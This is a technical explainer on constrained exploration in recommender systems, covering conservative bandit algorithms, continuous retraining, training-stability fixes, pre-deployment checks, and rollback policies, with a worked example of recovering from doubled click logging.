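Garcelon and colleagues compared the versions on 70 simulated problems with ten options each and a permitted loss of 5%. In the problem where the changes helped least, counting actual rewards cut regret by 43%, the wider choice cut it by 12%, and the two together cut it by more than 51%. On a public collection of joke ratings, CLUCB2 had less than half the regret of CLUCB, but those runs were unrealistically long, each simulating 100,000 recommendations to one person.

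Checkpoints give the algorithm more freedom. It may take a risk if playing the baseline afterwards would bring the total back above the floor by the next checkpoint. With a check at midnight, the example feed would not need to spend a day building up a margin first. It could show the 3.0% item on 50,000 requests in the morning, falling 950 clicks below the floor, and make them up by playing the baseline on the remaining 950,000 requests. It would miss the floor if the baseline's servers went down in the afternoon or its click rate fell. Garcelon and colleagues therefore use a lower bound on the baseline's reward to calculate how much it can make up. If the checks can come at any time, the algorithm can't safely rely on future rewards, and the constraint has to hold at every step.

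### One new item in a trusted list

Moradipari and colleagues propose a floor on the expected click rate of every request, which removes the budget. The example feed could never choose the 3.0% item with certainty, no matter how many clicks it had saved. It could still give the item a 5% chance on each request, because the expected click rate would be $0.05 \times 3.0\% + 0.95 \times 5.0\% = 4.90\%$, which meets the floor.

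Katariya, Kveton and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Exploration using Interleaving*, note that both a cumulative budget and an ordinary A/B test can give a visitor a list with nothing good in it, even when the expected loss is acceptable. They propose placing one new item among trusted ones. For a list of ten films, the system makes ten versions, each with nine trusted films and one new one. A new film permanently replaces a trusted one only when the lower end of its estimated value range exceeds the trusted film's value, so the trusted list improves over time.

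The method takes ten requests to try the films that an unconstrained algorithm could try in one, so its regret bound has a term that grows with the number of places minus one, which is nine here.

In tests on film ratings, the baseline was the eleventh to twentieth most popular of 200 films. The interleaving algorithm never broke its constraint. An unconstrained algorithm had lower regret but broke the constraint more than 16,000 times. When each list also had to contain one film from every genre, the unconstrained algorithm broke the constraint more than 158,000 times, on about a third of its lists.

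The constraint counts how many items are worse than the ones they replace, but not how much worse they are. Suppose the example feed showed ten items, each with a click rate of 5.00%, and one was replaced by an item with a rate of 3.0%. The average would fall to 4.80%, which is below the floor even though nine of the ten items are unchanged. The team would have to limit such lists to half of the requests. A dull film and an offensive one also count the same, so harmful items need a separate filter. The method assumes that a list's value is the sum of its items' values, regardless of their positions.

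### Switching only to a policy that looks better

The Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) has no budget for losses. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, start with the baseline in production and train a new policy on its log. After each interaction, they calculate a lower bound for the new policy and an upper bound for the deployed one. SEA switches when

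$$\text{lower bound}(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; \text{upper bound}(\pi_{\text{deployed}}).$$

The new policy then makes different choices and collects data that the old one never would have. Training continues, and SEA can switch again later.

This rule is much stricter than a floor. The candidate passed the offline test because its lower bound from 500,000 requests, 5.06%, was above 4.90%. Under SEA's rule it could not be deployed yet, because the same formula gives the baseline an upper bound of about 5.09%. SEA's own bounds would be even wider because it does not clip the weights. Without clipping, if the rarest choice in the log has a probability of 0.1%, the range term alone takes 1.7 percentage points off the lower bound.

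Jagerman and colleagues tested SEA on three classification data sets and three ranking data sets, and deliberately trained the baselines on very little data. The table shows the average gain over the baseline on the ranking data sets, measured in NDCG@10, which scores the top ten results. Each run simulated ten million queries. With reliable clicks, users never clicked on irrelevant documents and always clicked on the best ones they noticed. With near-random clicks, the probability of clicking on a document they noticed ranged only from 40% to 60%.

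| Data set | SEA, reliable clicks | Unconstrained ranker, reliable clicks | SEA, near-random clicks | Unconstrained ranker, near-random clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSLR-WEB10K | 0.100 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.085 |
| Yahoo! Webscope | 0.067 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.040 |
| Istella-s | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.000 | −0.014 |

With near-random clicks, SEA never switched. On Istella-s, this kept users from being shown a ranker that was significantly worse than the baseline over the first 100,000 queries, but on the other two data sets users missed a large improvement. When SEA did switch, the new data helped it learn a better ranker. With reliable clicks on MSLR-WEB10K, its final ranker scored 0.43, compared with 0.35 for a method that learned only from the baseline's log.

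A version that compared the two estimates without bounds was just as safe in all of these experiments and often learned faster. The bounds may still prevent rare failures that the simulations didn't produce, but the results give no evidence that they were necessary.

The formal guarantee also has limits. It gives each check at least a 90% chance of not deploying a worse policy, but the overall risk of error grows with the number of checks, as it does with the number of releases. The proof also requires test data that was not used in training, but the published algorithm trains and tests on the same log.

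### Carrying a surplus into the next release

SEA can switch policies after any interaction, but many companies can't replace a policy that often. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) spreads exploration over a few releases, typically two to five. It focuses on items that the logging policy could not show.

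Their first method, Safe OPG, covers a single release. It splits the log in half, trains on one half and checks the high-confidence lower bound on the other. If the bound is too low, training puts more weight on imitating logged choices that earned rewards, and if the bound is higher than necessary, it puts less. Because these checks are repeated, the test half can influence the policy, but only through that weight.

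Safe OPG is unlikely to show new items because they have no logged clicks, so each counts as zero in the lower bound. Even if everything else were known perfectly, the example feed could give new items at most 2% of its requests before the bound fell to 4.90%.

DEPSUE, the method for several releases, lets a good release pay for a riskier one. If $C$ is the floor, the policy for release $k$ has to satisfy

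$$\hat V_-(\pi_k) + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \hat V_{\text{on}}(\pi_j) \;>\; kC,$$

where $\hat V_-$ is the lower bound for the new policy and $\hat V_{\text{on}}$ is the average reward that an earlier release actually earned. If the example feed's first release earned 5.1%, the second would need a lower bound of only

$$2 \times 4.9\% - 5.1\% = 4.7\%.$$

If its familiar items earned 5.0%, the second release could then give new items up to 6% of requests instead of 2%.

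The formula gives every release the same weight, however long it lasts. If the first release ran for one week at 5.1% and the second for four weeks at 4.7%, the average over the five weeks would be 4.78%, well below the floor. In the experiments, all releases in a run had the same amount of data, so this problem could not arise. A team with releases of different lengths should weight each release by its number of requests.

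Kiyohara and colleagues first built a simulator from a million film ratings, with 800 films that the logging policy could show and 200 new ones. They set the floor at 95% of the logging policy's value. Two methods without a safety constraint often fell below it. One failed mainly when the logging policy was good, because it overestimated poor films, and the other when the logging policy was mediocre or bad. Safe OPG never fell below the floor but showed almost no new films, even when the logging policy was worse than choosing at random. With two or five releases, DEPSUE stayed above the floor and showed more new films than Safe OPG.

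The other experiment used Wiki10-31K, a collection of about 20,000 documents with topic labels. Documents stood in for users and labels for items, with 8,000 familiar labels and 2,000 new ones. A correct label earned a reward 80% of the time and an incorrect one 20%. Each table cell lists results for a poor, a medium and a near-optimal logging policy, in that order, from 30 runs each.

| Method | Runs below the floor | Value compared with the logging policy | Share of new items |
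|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained learning | 30 / 30 / 30 | 84% / 67% / 56% | 17% / 12% / 13% |
| Unconstrained, with pessimistic reward estimates | 30 / 30 / 30 | 84% / 69% / 59% | 28% / 25% / 30% |
| Logging policy on 95% of requests, random new items on 5% | 0 / 0 / 0 | 99% / 98% / 98% | 5% / 5% / 5% |
| DEPSUE, one release | 0 / 0 / 0 | 109% / 110% / 104% | 9.1% / 3.2% / 1.1% |
| DEPSUE, two releases | 0 / 0 / 0 | 106% / 109% / 103% | 10.0% / 3.6% / 1.1% |
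| DEPSUE, five releases | 0 / 0 / 2 | 103% / 101% / 97% | 10.8% / 6.7% / 2.4% |

In the paper's results, DEPSUE failed to satisfy the constraint in two of 30 runs with five releases and a near-optimal logging policy, although the text says it satisfied the constraint perfectly. The paper counts these failures as within the permitted error rate, but 30 runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Two failures in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 22%, and no failures would be compatible with a rate of nearly 10%.

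The near-optimal column matters most to a company whose baseline is already good. In that column, the simple mixture of 95% old policy and 5% random new items did better than five releases of DEPSUE on all three measures. DEPSUE with one or two releases had a higher value, but gave new items only about 1% of requests. DEPSUE is most useful when the current policy leaves a lot of room for improvement.

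### From simulations to a live feed

Wu, Garcelon, Katariya, Jagerman, Kiyohara and their colleagues ran all their experiments in simulations or on recorded data. None reported running their algorithms on a platform's live traffic, although several worked at companies such as Facebook, Adobe, Google and Sony. Katariya and colleagues wrote in 2018 that industry had not widely adopted bandit algorithms, mainly because people feared poor or even disastrous recommendations. According to Jagerman and colleagues, companies commonly evaluate a new policy on held-out data, deploy it, and repeat the process periodically.

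Several assumptions may not hold on a live feed, including that the team knows the baseline's reward. Suppose a holiday raises all click rates by a tenth, so that the baseline would earn 5.50% and the floor is 5.39%. An exploratory policy that earns 5.20% is below the floor, but over a million requests, an algorithm still set to a baseline of 5.00% adds 3,000 clicks to the budget when it should subtract 1,900. The version by Wu and colleagues that estimates the baseline's reward has regret of the same order as when the reward is known. However, it averages over the whole history and would adjust slowly to a holiday, so the team would still need a control group.

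Changes in individual items cause just as much trouble. Suppose the feed has shown a news video 100,000 times with a click rate of 6%, and the rate then drops to 2%. The video's overall average stays above 5.00% for another 33,000 showings. Those showings lose about 1,000 clicks compared with the baseline, which is the whole daily budget. Wu and colleagues also describe a version for alternatives whose rewards can change in any way, but it still assumes that the baseline's reward is fixed. Its guaranteed limit on the extra regret from staying within the budget depends on the square of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is a million for the example feed instead of a thousand. They don't know whether a better algorithm or proof could lower this limit.

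Conservative UCB and its linear versions also require each reward before the next choice. A click arrives within seconds, but a purchase may take a week, and by then the system has made millions more choices. A cautious team could count every pending exploratory request as zero reward until its result arrives. On the example feed, a budget of 1,000 clicks would then cover 20,400 pending requests instead of 52,600. DEPSUE suits slow rewards better because the team can wait for the results of one release before training the next.

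CLUCB and CLUCB2 depend on the weighted sum being a suitable model. If people like 30-second videos and like one-minute videos even more, a linear model may predict that they will love ten-minute videos. More data on short videos would narrow the confidence interval around that prediction, and its lower bound could be far too high. Conservative UCB avoids this problem by treating each item separately, but it learns much more slowly. SEA and Safe OPG test policies without a reward model, but they need correct logged probabilities.

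### Who bears the losses

A cumulative budget limits the total number of lost clicks, regardless of how they are distributed among people. The example feed could use its 52,600 exploratory requests to give 5,260 people ten uncertain recommendations each, or 52,600 people one each. The expected loss for the company is the same, but ten bad recommendations in a row are much more likely to make someone leave than one. Katariya and colleagues cite an experiment by Schnabel and colleagues in support of spreading exploration thinly over all recommendations.

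The experiments would also fall more heavily on some users than others, because an algorithm that looks for uncertain but promising options finds most of them where it has the least data, such as among newcomers and speakers of less common languages. The surplus that offsets the losses from these experiments would come mostly from established users.

It is reasonable to argue that exploration benefits people about whom the platform knows little, since they often get poor recommendations and exploration is how those improve. Someone who stays for a year may gain far more than they lose in the first week. This argument does not hold for people who leave during that week, or for anyone whose data mainly improves recommendations for others. DEPSUE has a similar problem across releases, since the users of a riskier second release may not be the ones who benefited from the first.

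Past gains can therefore justify a loss in the company's total, but they are a weak reason to give a particular person a bad feed. It would help to limit exploration to one in twenty of each person's requests. If the items tried have a click rate of at least 3.0%, anyone whose click rate under the baseline is 5.00% would then have an expected rate of at least 4.90%. The feed could still explore on up to 50,000 requests a day, almost as many as the cumulative budget allows.

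## Retraining continuously and deciding when to roll back

Clicks collected through exploration are useful only once a model has trained on them. A large platform may update its live model every few minutes, which is too often for each update to go through a staged release lasting several days. Most of the vetting therefore has to be automatic, and the team needs a plan for harmful updates that pass the checks.

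### Why platforms keep training

Tastes and catalogues change quickly, so a model loses accuracy as it ages. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) measured this loss for a ByteDance system that trains on user actions as they arrive. They trained a model on the first five days of a week of public ad-click data, then continued training it on the last two days, updating it at different intervals. They scored the model by AUC, the probability that it rates a random clicked item above a random unclicked one.

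| Time between updates | AUC with continued training | AUC without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but the benefit seems to level off in their results, since shortening it from an hour to half an hour added only 0.02 points. In a live test on an ads model, continued training improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. That is far more than the 0.5% in the simulation, and they don't report how old the competing model was.

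More recent systems than Monolith keep similar schedules. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender that sends an updated model to its servers every 10 minutes. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) proposes making small updates on the serving machines, with a full synchronisation every hour to keep the local copies from drifting too far.

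Incremental training makes these schedules practical, but it also carries mistakes forward, because each model starts from the previous one. If a team trains from scratch on the last 21 days, one corrupted day is about 5% of the data and drops out after three weeks. If a team trains incrementally and each day's training moves an estimate a fifth of the way towards that day's data, about half of the error remains after three clean days and a tenth after ten.

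Even this recovery depends on new data. The feed soon collects evidence against an overestimate because it shows the item often, but an underestimate may persist for months because the feed stops showing the item except for exploration.

### Holding new weights near old ones

A model can also lose correct knowledge when it trains only on the latest data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Borisyuk, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *LiRank*, describe how LinkedIn limits it with a penalty. If $w$ stands for the model's weights, training on the data of period $t$ minimises

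$$\text{loss}_t(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big[c\,(w-w_0)^\top H_0\,(w-w_0) + (1-c)\,(w-w_{t-1})^\top H_{t-1}\,(w-w_{t-1})\Big].$$

Here $w_{t-1}$ are the previous model's weights and $w_0$ are those of a "cold start" model trained from scratch. The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the loss on older data rises when the weights change. The full matrix would be enormous for a large model, so LinkedIn keeps only one number per weight, which it approximates from squared gradients.

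The penalty pulls each weight toward its previous value, and the pull grows as the weight moves farther away. Suppose that $c$ is 0, a weight was previously 0.6, today's data alone would set it to 1.0, and the older data constrain it 20 times as strongly as today's. With $\lambda = 1$ the weight moves only to 0.62, and with $\lambda = 0.2$ it moves to 0.68. LinkedIn calls $\lambda$ the forgetting factor, although a larger value means less forgetting.

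The "cold weight" $c$ adds a pull towards the cold-start model. With $c = 0.1$ and equally firm springs, a model weight that new data don't affect moves a tenth of the way back to $w_0$ at each update. An error that entered after the cold start would halve in about seven updates, even for an item that the feed no longer shows. Correct knowledge about that item would fade at the same rate. If the cold-start model learned from corrupted data, the pull would keep bringing the fault back.

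LinkedIn tested the method on its feed, with 21 days of data for the cold start and six daily updates, and on its ads, with 14 days and four half-day updates. Training took 96% less time than a cold start, about as expected when using a twentieth of the data or less. The estimated rate of likes, comments and reposts rose by 1.02% on the feed, and AUC rose by 0.18% on ads. Both gains were measured against the cold-start model, which had not trained on the newer days, so they show that fresh data help but not how much the penalty contributes. So few updates also can't show whether errors build up over months. *From Features to Transformers* (Borisyuk, Hertel and colleagues, 2025) describes a later LinkedIn ranker that is transformer-based and needs far fewer hand-designed inputs, so the results may not carry over to the company's current models.

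### When training breaks down

Sometimes an update ruins the model. Tang, Sathiamoorthy and colleagues studied this at YouTube in *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (2023). The training loss can jump and then recover, usually without lasting harm. If training fully diverges, the loss stays high, AUC drops to 50%, and the model ranks videos at random.

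The cause is a step that is too large for the shape of the loss. Take a single weight with the loss $10w^2$, whose slope is $20w$. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight to

$$w - \eta \cdot 20w = (1 - 20\eta)\,w.$$

With $\eta = 0.09$, each step multiplies the weight by −0.8, so it approaches zero, the best value. With $\eta = 0.11$, the factor is −1.2, and after 20 steps the weight is 38 times as far from zero as at the start.

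Recommenders are prone to unstable training because their data keep changing. They need a high learning rate to keep up, and Tang and colleagues think that a sudden change in the data can make the loss steeper. YouTube's ranker also predicts several responses with shared layers, so a problem in one prediction task can disturb the others.

Their remedy, Clippy, limits how much any weight can change in one step. If $\Delta_i$ is the proposed change to weight $w_i$, Clippy multiplies all changes in that layer by

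$$\sigma = \min\Big(1,\; \min_i \frac{0.5\,|w_i| + 0.01}{|\Delta_i|}\Big).$$

A weight of 0.2 may change by at most 0.11. If training proposes a change of 1.1, the whole layer's update shrinks to a tenth of its size. Older methods measure the total size of a layer's gradients and can miss a large change in a few weights.

In tests on a simplified YouTube model, training without any such treatment diverged at all three model sizes. On the most complex version, Clippy reached an AUC of 72.37%, against 72.27% for the best alternative, a difference that Tang and colleagues consider very significant. YouTube uses Clippy in some production models. But it does not protect against corrupted clicks that shift the weights a little at every step.

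### Checks before an automatic push

A push sends new weights to the servers that answer requests. Before each push for the example feed, a team might require the new weights to pass five checks. The checks' limits are illustrative.

| Check | Requirement | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Record counts, missing values and clicks per request stay in their usual range for each app version | Broken logging or a missing table |
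| Held-out loss | The error on recent data kept out of training is no higher than the live model's | Diverged or poorly fitted model |
| Calibration | Actual clicks divided by predicted clicks is between 0.98 and 1.02 | Scores that are too high or too low |
| Score shift | The top item differs from the live model's on at most 5% of recorded requests | Unexpectedly large change in behaviour |
| Load test | At peak traffic, the slowest 1% of requests take less than 800 milliseconds | Model too slow or too large |

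*Trinity* (2026), which describes a recommender for people with little history, uses two such checks. A new model replaces the old one only if AUC improves and the ratio of actual to predicted clicks moves no more than a small tolerance further from its target. A strict version of this rule would, by chance, reject about half of all updates that were neither better nor worse. One rejected update does little harm, but several in a row leave an outdated model in place, so the age of the live model needs its own alert.

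The limits have to suit the amount of data. The 2% calibration limit works for a day's clicks, but with only an hour's clicks, it would reject more than a third of sound updates by chance. A team could calculate the ratio over the past 24 hours instead, though a new fault would take longer to show up.

After a rejection, the team also has to choose which model to resume training from. If training resumes from the rejected model, the fault carries over into the next candidate. Resuming from the last accepted model avoids this, but only if the team also excludes the data that caused the rejection.

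### Retrain, alert or roll back

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) designed RAR, a system that can respond to a live model's worsening results by retraining it, alerting an engineer or restoring the previous model. They tested RAR on general prediction tasks, such as classifying insects from sensor readings, and used no data from recommenders.

RAR is always in one of five states. It normally serves the current model. A new model passes through two canary states, and a rollback leads to either a soft or a hard hold, during which RAR restricts retraining.

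Three gates have to open before RAR retrains:

1. A statistical detector has signalled a change in the data or in the model's errors.
2. Labels, meaning the correct answers, have arrived for at least 70% of the planned training window of 2,700 records. All of these records must date from after the estimated start of the change.
3. The current model's accuracy has fallen by at least a set amount, 5 percentage points by default, from its level before the change. RAR leaves a gap of 200 records before the estimated start, because the detector needs time to react and the latest "before" records may already be affected.

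If the detector fires but one of the other gates stays closed, RAR sends an alert and keeps the current model. It can still retrain after more labels arrive.

The new model first receives 20% of the traffic until RAR has 300 labelled results. It then receives all of it for another 600, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. To replace the old model, the new one must win clearly enough on the cases that only one of them got right. If the new model alone was right $n_1$ times and the old one alone $n_2$ times, the rule is

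$$\frac{n_1 - n_2}{\sqrt{n_1 + n_2}} \ge 1.$$

RAR keeps the new model after a result of 56 to 44, which gives 1.2, but keeps the old one after 54 to 46, which gives 0.8. These windows are far too small for a feed, where 300 requests produce about 15 clicks.

During either canary stage, RAR rolls back for one of three main reasons, and the reason determines the hold.

| Reason for the rollback | Hold | When retraining may resume |
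|---|---|---|
| Input data stay corrupted, for example with frozen or missing values | Hard, up to 5,000 records | After 200 clean records in a row, or when the hold expires |
| New model is worse than the old one by more than a set margin | Soft, 1,500 records | When the hold expires, or earlier in an emergency |
| New model is worse than always guessing the most common answer | Soft, 1,500 records | When the hold expires, or earlier in an emergency |

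An emergency means that accuracy has fallen much further than the third gate requires, enough labels are available, the inputs are clean, and a minimum time has passed. It makes sense for the holds to differ, because a model retrained on corrupted inputs would learn the fault, however badly the current model performs. When the hold follows a poor model instead, the world may have changed, and a long wait could do more harm than another attempt at retraining.

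### Two clocks for late labels

Labels such as purchases can arrive days late, but a system can detect missing data in a request within seconds. RAR therefore calculates accuracy only up to the latest point for which labels should have arrived, but uses the current time for its input quality checks and timers.

Mixing the clocks causes false conclusions. If half of all purchases happened within a day of the recommendation and the rest over the next six days, a model released yesterday would show half as many purchases per request as last week's complete figures, even if it were just as good. An automatic rule might then roll it back. The separate clock for inputs also lets RAR end a hard hold as soon as the data are clean, long before any label could confirm that they are.

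Late labels slow down every stage. With a delay of 800 records, RAR needs about 2,690 records before it can retrain, 2,300 for the first canary stage and 1,400 for the second, or 6,390 in all. If conditions change again sooner than that, RAR is still adapting to the previous change. In one test stream, conditions reversed every 2,253 records, and RAR did worse in 25 of 30 runs than a model that never changed.

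### What the comparison found

Sadeghian and colleagues compared RAR with six other policies on 13 data streams, eight real and five made by adding faults or changes to real data. A policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for its actions. They measured the penalty for a retrain in wrong predictions, and set the penalty for an alert at 5% of that and for a rollback at 20%. The six other policies were doing nothing, retraining on a schedule, retraining whenever the detector fired, doing the same with the canary added, only sending alerts, and retraining only when the expected benefit exceeded the penalty for a retrain.

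RAR did not do best overall, contrary to expectations. When a retrain cost no more than one wrong prediction, scheduled or detector-triggered retraining had the highest or joint highest average score on every stream. RAR beat never retraining, scheduled retraining and detector-triggered retraining all at once on four streams, and only within certain cost ranges.

| Stream | Cost of one retrain, in wrong predictions |
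|---|---|
| Electricity data with a corrupted period followed by a real change | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest types | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest types with an added gradual change | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity data with an added abrupt change | 237 to 961 |

Below these ranges, a retrain counts as so few wrong predictions that holding back doesn't help, and above them it counts as so many that not retraining is best. The four streams come from only two original data sets, so the evidence is weaker than four streams would suggest. The policy that weighed retraining against wrong predictions also beat RAR on 10 of the 13 streams when a retrain counted as 1 or 10 wrong predictions. When it counted as 1,000, RAR did better on five streams and worse on seven.

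If a full retrain cost as much as 1,000 wrong predictions and incremental training saved 96% of that, as it did at LinkedIn, an incremental update would cost as much as 40 wrong predictions, just below the lowest range in the table. Updates that cheap remove much of the financial reason to wait, so a team that still waits has to justify the delay by the harm a bad update could do.

The canary also did poorly. Removing it from RAR raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams when the score counted each retrain as one wrong prediction. RAR can roll back only during a canary, so this version had no rollback either. The canary rejected many new models that would have helped, and on the forest data RAR completed about 60 retrains per run with the canary and 99 without it. But the score uses average accuracy, which counts every error equally, whether an outdated model loses a shop a few sales or a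 feed shows people violent videos.

RAR probably handles corrupted data better than its test scores suggest. On a stream of airline records with subtle faults, RAR rolled back a poor model after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, yet finished 25,819 points behind detector-triggered retraining. It finished 28,735 points behind on the same records without the added faults, so most of the gap seems to come from how RAR handles this data set in general. Its new models trained on fewer records than its rivals' models did, and the type of model mattered more than the choice of policy.

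RAR did avoid unnecessary work, retraining only an eighth to a third as often as detector-triggered retraining before the added changes. Two differences limit how far any of these results apply to a recommender. In the study, every record eventually gets a correct label, whatever the model predicted, while a feed gets feedback only on the items it shows. The added corruption also affected the inputs but left the labels correct.

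### Three days of doubled clicks

Corrupted labels are harder to catch. Suppose the earlier fault, in which an app update makes some phones record every click twice, begins on Monday morning and affects a fifth of the example feed's requests. To keep the numbers simple, the feed chooses between two items, A and B, and its model's inputs don't include which phone a person uses.

| Item | Click rate on other phones | Click rate on faulty phones | Real average | Recorded average |
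|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2% | 4.2% | 5.00% | 5.84% |
| B | 4.6% | 5.8% | 4.84% | 6.00% |

The live model rightly shows A. The next model learns from the recorded clicks and prefers B, which puts the real click rate below the 4.90% floor. The feed loses 1,600 clicks a day while its dashboard reports a record high. Most of the checks would let this model through:

| Check | Result | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
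| Missing or malformed records | None, since each extra click looks valid | Yes |
| Clicks per request by app version | Rate on faulty phones doubles from 4.2% to 8.4% | No |
| Held-out loss | New model predicts the doubled clicks better than the live one | Yes |
| Calibration | Recorded clicks match the new model's predictions | Yes |
| Score shift | Top item changes on every request | No |
| Load test | Normal speed | Yes |
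| Canary | 6.00% recorded for the new model, 5.84% for the old | Yes |

The canary shows a gain of 0.16 points when the real effect is a loss of 0.16. No sequential test or larger group of users would correct this, because both groups include faulty phones. The score shift stops the push but doesn't identify the cause, and an engineer who looks at the canary may well approve the model by hand. Only the click rate by app version points to the cause. A second source would also help, such as the servers' count of items opened.

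RAR would probably have made the same mistake. The live model's predictions suddenly look 14% too low, so the detector fires and measured performance falls. Labels are also plentiful, so all three gates can open. RAR's quality check examines inputs, so it would detect the fault only if those inputs included a click counter that had changed enough.

Suppose that engineers find the fault on Wednesday evening and restore Sunday night's model. The fault is still present in several places:

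- The log contains three days of doubled clicks, and the next incremental update would train the restored model on them.
- Counters that serve as inputs are too high. If the feed showed B throughout, its weekly click count is about 10% above the real figure, and it stays too high until the last bad day drops out a week later.
- Cached lists from the faulty model remain in use until they expire, and the popularity list now puts B first, because it uses the same clicks.
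- Alarms may use the wrong reference. Once the phones count correctly, the recorded click rate drops from 6.00% to 5.00%, which looks like a 17% loss and could trigger a rollback of the healthy model.

A full recovery has to deal with all of them, in an order that stops the fault from spreading again:

1. Stop training and automatic pushes. If people are seeing harmful recommendations, use the kill switch as well.
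2. Find out when the fault began, here from the release time of the app update.
3. Restore a model that finished training before then.
4. Repair the log. If both copies of a click carry the same request number, delete one. If they don't, leave out every request from the faulty phones. Removing only their clicks would make it look as if these people never click on anything.
5. Recalculate the counters, the popularity list and the alarm references, and delete cached lists created since the fault began.
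6. Train on the repaired data, run the checks, and release the result to a canary before resuming automatic updates.

### Keeping a version that can return

Step 3 requires a clean copy of the model's parameters. Monolith saves a snapshot of its parameters once a day so that it can recover when a machine fails. Liu and colleagues at ByteDance calculate that, with 1,000 machines and 15 million daily users, one machine fails every ten days and the system loses a day of learning for about 15,000 users. They found that saving this rarely caused almost no loss of quality. Corrupted data are harder to recover from, because every snapshot since Monday contains the fault. A team that keeps only the latest snapshot would have no clean copy by Tuesday. Restoring Sunday's snapshot also discards three days of correct learning about all users, unless the team can retrain on the repaired log.

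An old model also has to work with the current system. In Monolith, the servers receive new parameters for individual users and items about every minute, but new parameters for the shared network only once a day. Liu and colleagues saw no noticeable harm from this mismatch, since the shared network changes slowly. But a network from last month may not work with today's item parameters, so engineers who restore one part should restore the other from the same time.

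The same applies to everything else the model depends on, including the code that calculates its inputs, the tables that translate item codes and the settings that combine its scores. If someone changed an input from minutes to seconds on Tuesday, Sunday's model would treat a 5-minute visit as 300 minutes. A team can store all these parts together under one version number and keep the old input calculations running for as long as it might need the old model. The restored model has never trained on items added since Sunday, so the feed needs a default score for them.

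### Oscillation and the case for waiting

Rollbacks can recur if the cause isn't fixed. The system restores the old model, retrains on the same data, produces the same bad model and rolls back again. With hourly training, this could happen up to 24 times a day, and each attempt would expose the canary's users to the fault. It helps to limit attempts, for example by stopping automatic training after two rollbacks for the same reason until an engineer has investigated.

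A fixed waiting period also prevents the cycle, but it can leave the system unable to respond to a real change. Sadeghian and colleagues planned to test this, but a rollback for an unrelated reason upset the timing, and neither design was locked when the real change came. They then built a new stream with corrupted data, followed by a short clean period and then a real change. In all 30 runs, a single waiting period of 5,000 records was still in force when the change arrived, while RAR had ended its hard hold 146 records earlier. RAR's overall accuracy was 4.5 percentage points higher. The researchers treat this as proof only that the mechanism can work, because both designs would still have been waiting if the change had come 200 records earlier.

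Waiting is right when retraining can't yet help, because the data are suspect or too few labels have arrived. It can also be right when the loss is small or temporary. The cost-aware policy in the study retrains only if

$$\text{accuracy lost} \times \text{records until the next change} \ge \text{cost of a retrain}.$$

On the example feed, suppose the click rate has slipped by 0.02 points during a five-day festival. Retraining could recover at most 200 clicks a day, or 1,000 in total. If training, checking and releasing a special model costs more than those clicks are worth, the team should leave the model alone. For changes that return regularly, such as weekends, the team can give the model the day of the week as an input so that it doesn't have to relearn the pattern each time.

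The team also can't wait indefinitely, because the restored model keeps ageing. If it starts at 5.00% and loses 0.05 points a day against a model trained on current, clean data, it falls to 4.90% after two days. Engineers repairing the click log on Wednesday evening would have until Friday evening. If the repair takes longer, they can train a temporary model on the four-fifths of requests that came from unaffected phones. That model would be trained on less data from people with faulty phones, so the team should check its results for them separately.
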